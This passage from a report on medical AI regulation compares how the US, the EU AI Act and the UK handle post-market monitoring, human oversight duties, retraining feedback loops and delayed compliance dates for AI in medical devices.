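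Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth companies, called for manufacturers to be accountable, for wider use of PCCPs and for joint federal and state test programmes. Such accountability does not settle who pays when a patient is harmed. The paper suggests comparing some devices with an average clinician, and Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how that standard would fit with legal liability.

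Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. As of December 2026, a hospital that wants re-benchmarking, notice of model changes or access to monitoring data therefore has to write these into its contract with the supplier.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers monitoring and feedback in more detail. It classifies most AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. It also lists emergency triage systems as high-risk.

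| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and make them aware of automation bias |
| 15 | Provider | If the system keeps learning in use, reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs |
| 26 | Organisation using the system | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk |
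| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan |

Article 15 addresses the retraining loops described earlier. Its wording covers systems that continue to learn after release, so it fits less well when a developer collects a year of distorted records and trains a separate new version. Article 26 gives hospitals a legal duty to suspend use of a system, so they need a named person with the authority to do it.

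These duties do not yet apply to most medical AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as emergency triage and 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the start date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives manufacturers a reason to avoid such changes. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements.

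The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires manufacturers to keep a surveillance plan, report serious incidents and act on what they learn. It has no specific rule on feedback loops, so manufacturers have to recognise them as a risk themselves.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain strengthened its surveillance rules for medical devices in June 2025. Manufacturers must now have a surveillance plan for each device and report most serious incidents within 15 days. In September 2025 the medicines regulator set up a National Commission on AI in healthcare to recommend a new regulatory framework during 2026.

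The trend in 2026 has been towards conditional use with monitoring. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted oversight from approval to real-world use during the year, and that patients will benefit only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. Yesil reports that recent draft guidance would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period in the NHS instead of full adoption. This resembles the exchange the FDA is considering, but adds a fixed end date by which wider use has to be justified.

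In England, the safety standard DCB0160 requires each NHS organisation that deploys health software to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and to keep a log of hazards. The standard covers ordinary software as well as AI, and it does not prescribe a control chart or a safety limit. But it does give staff someone to report an alarm to, and a hospital in any country could copy it without waiting for new law.
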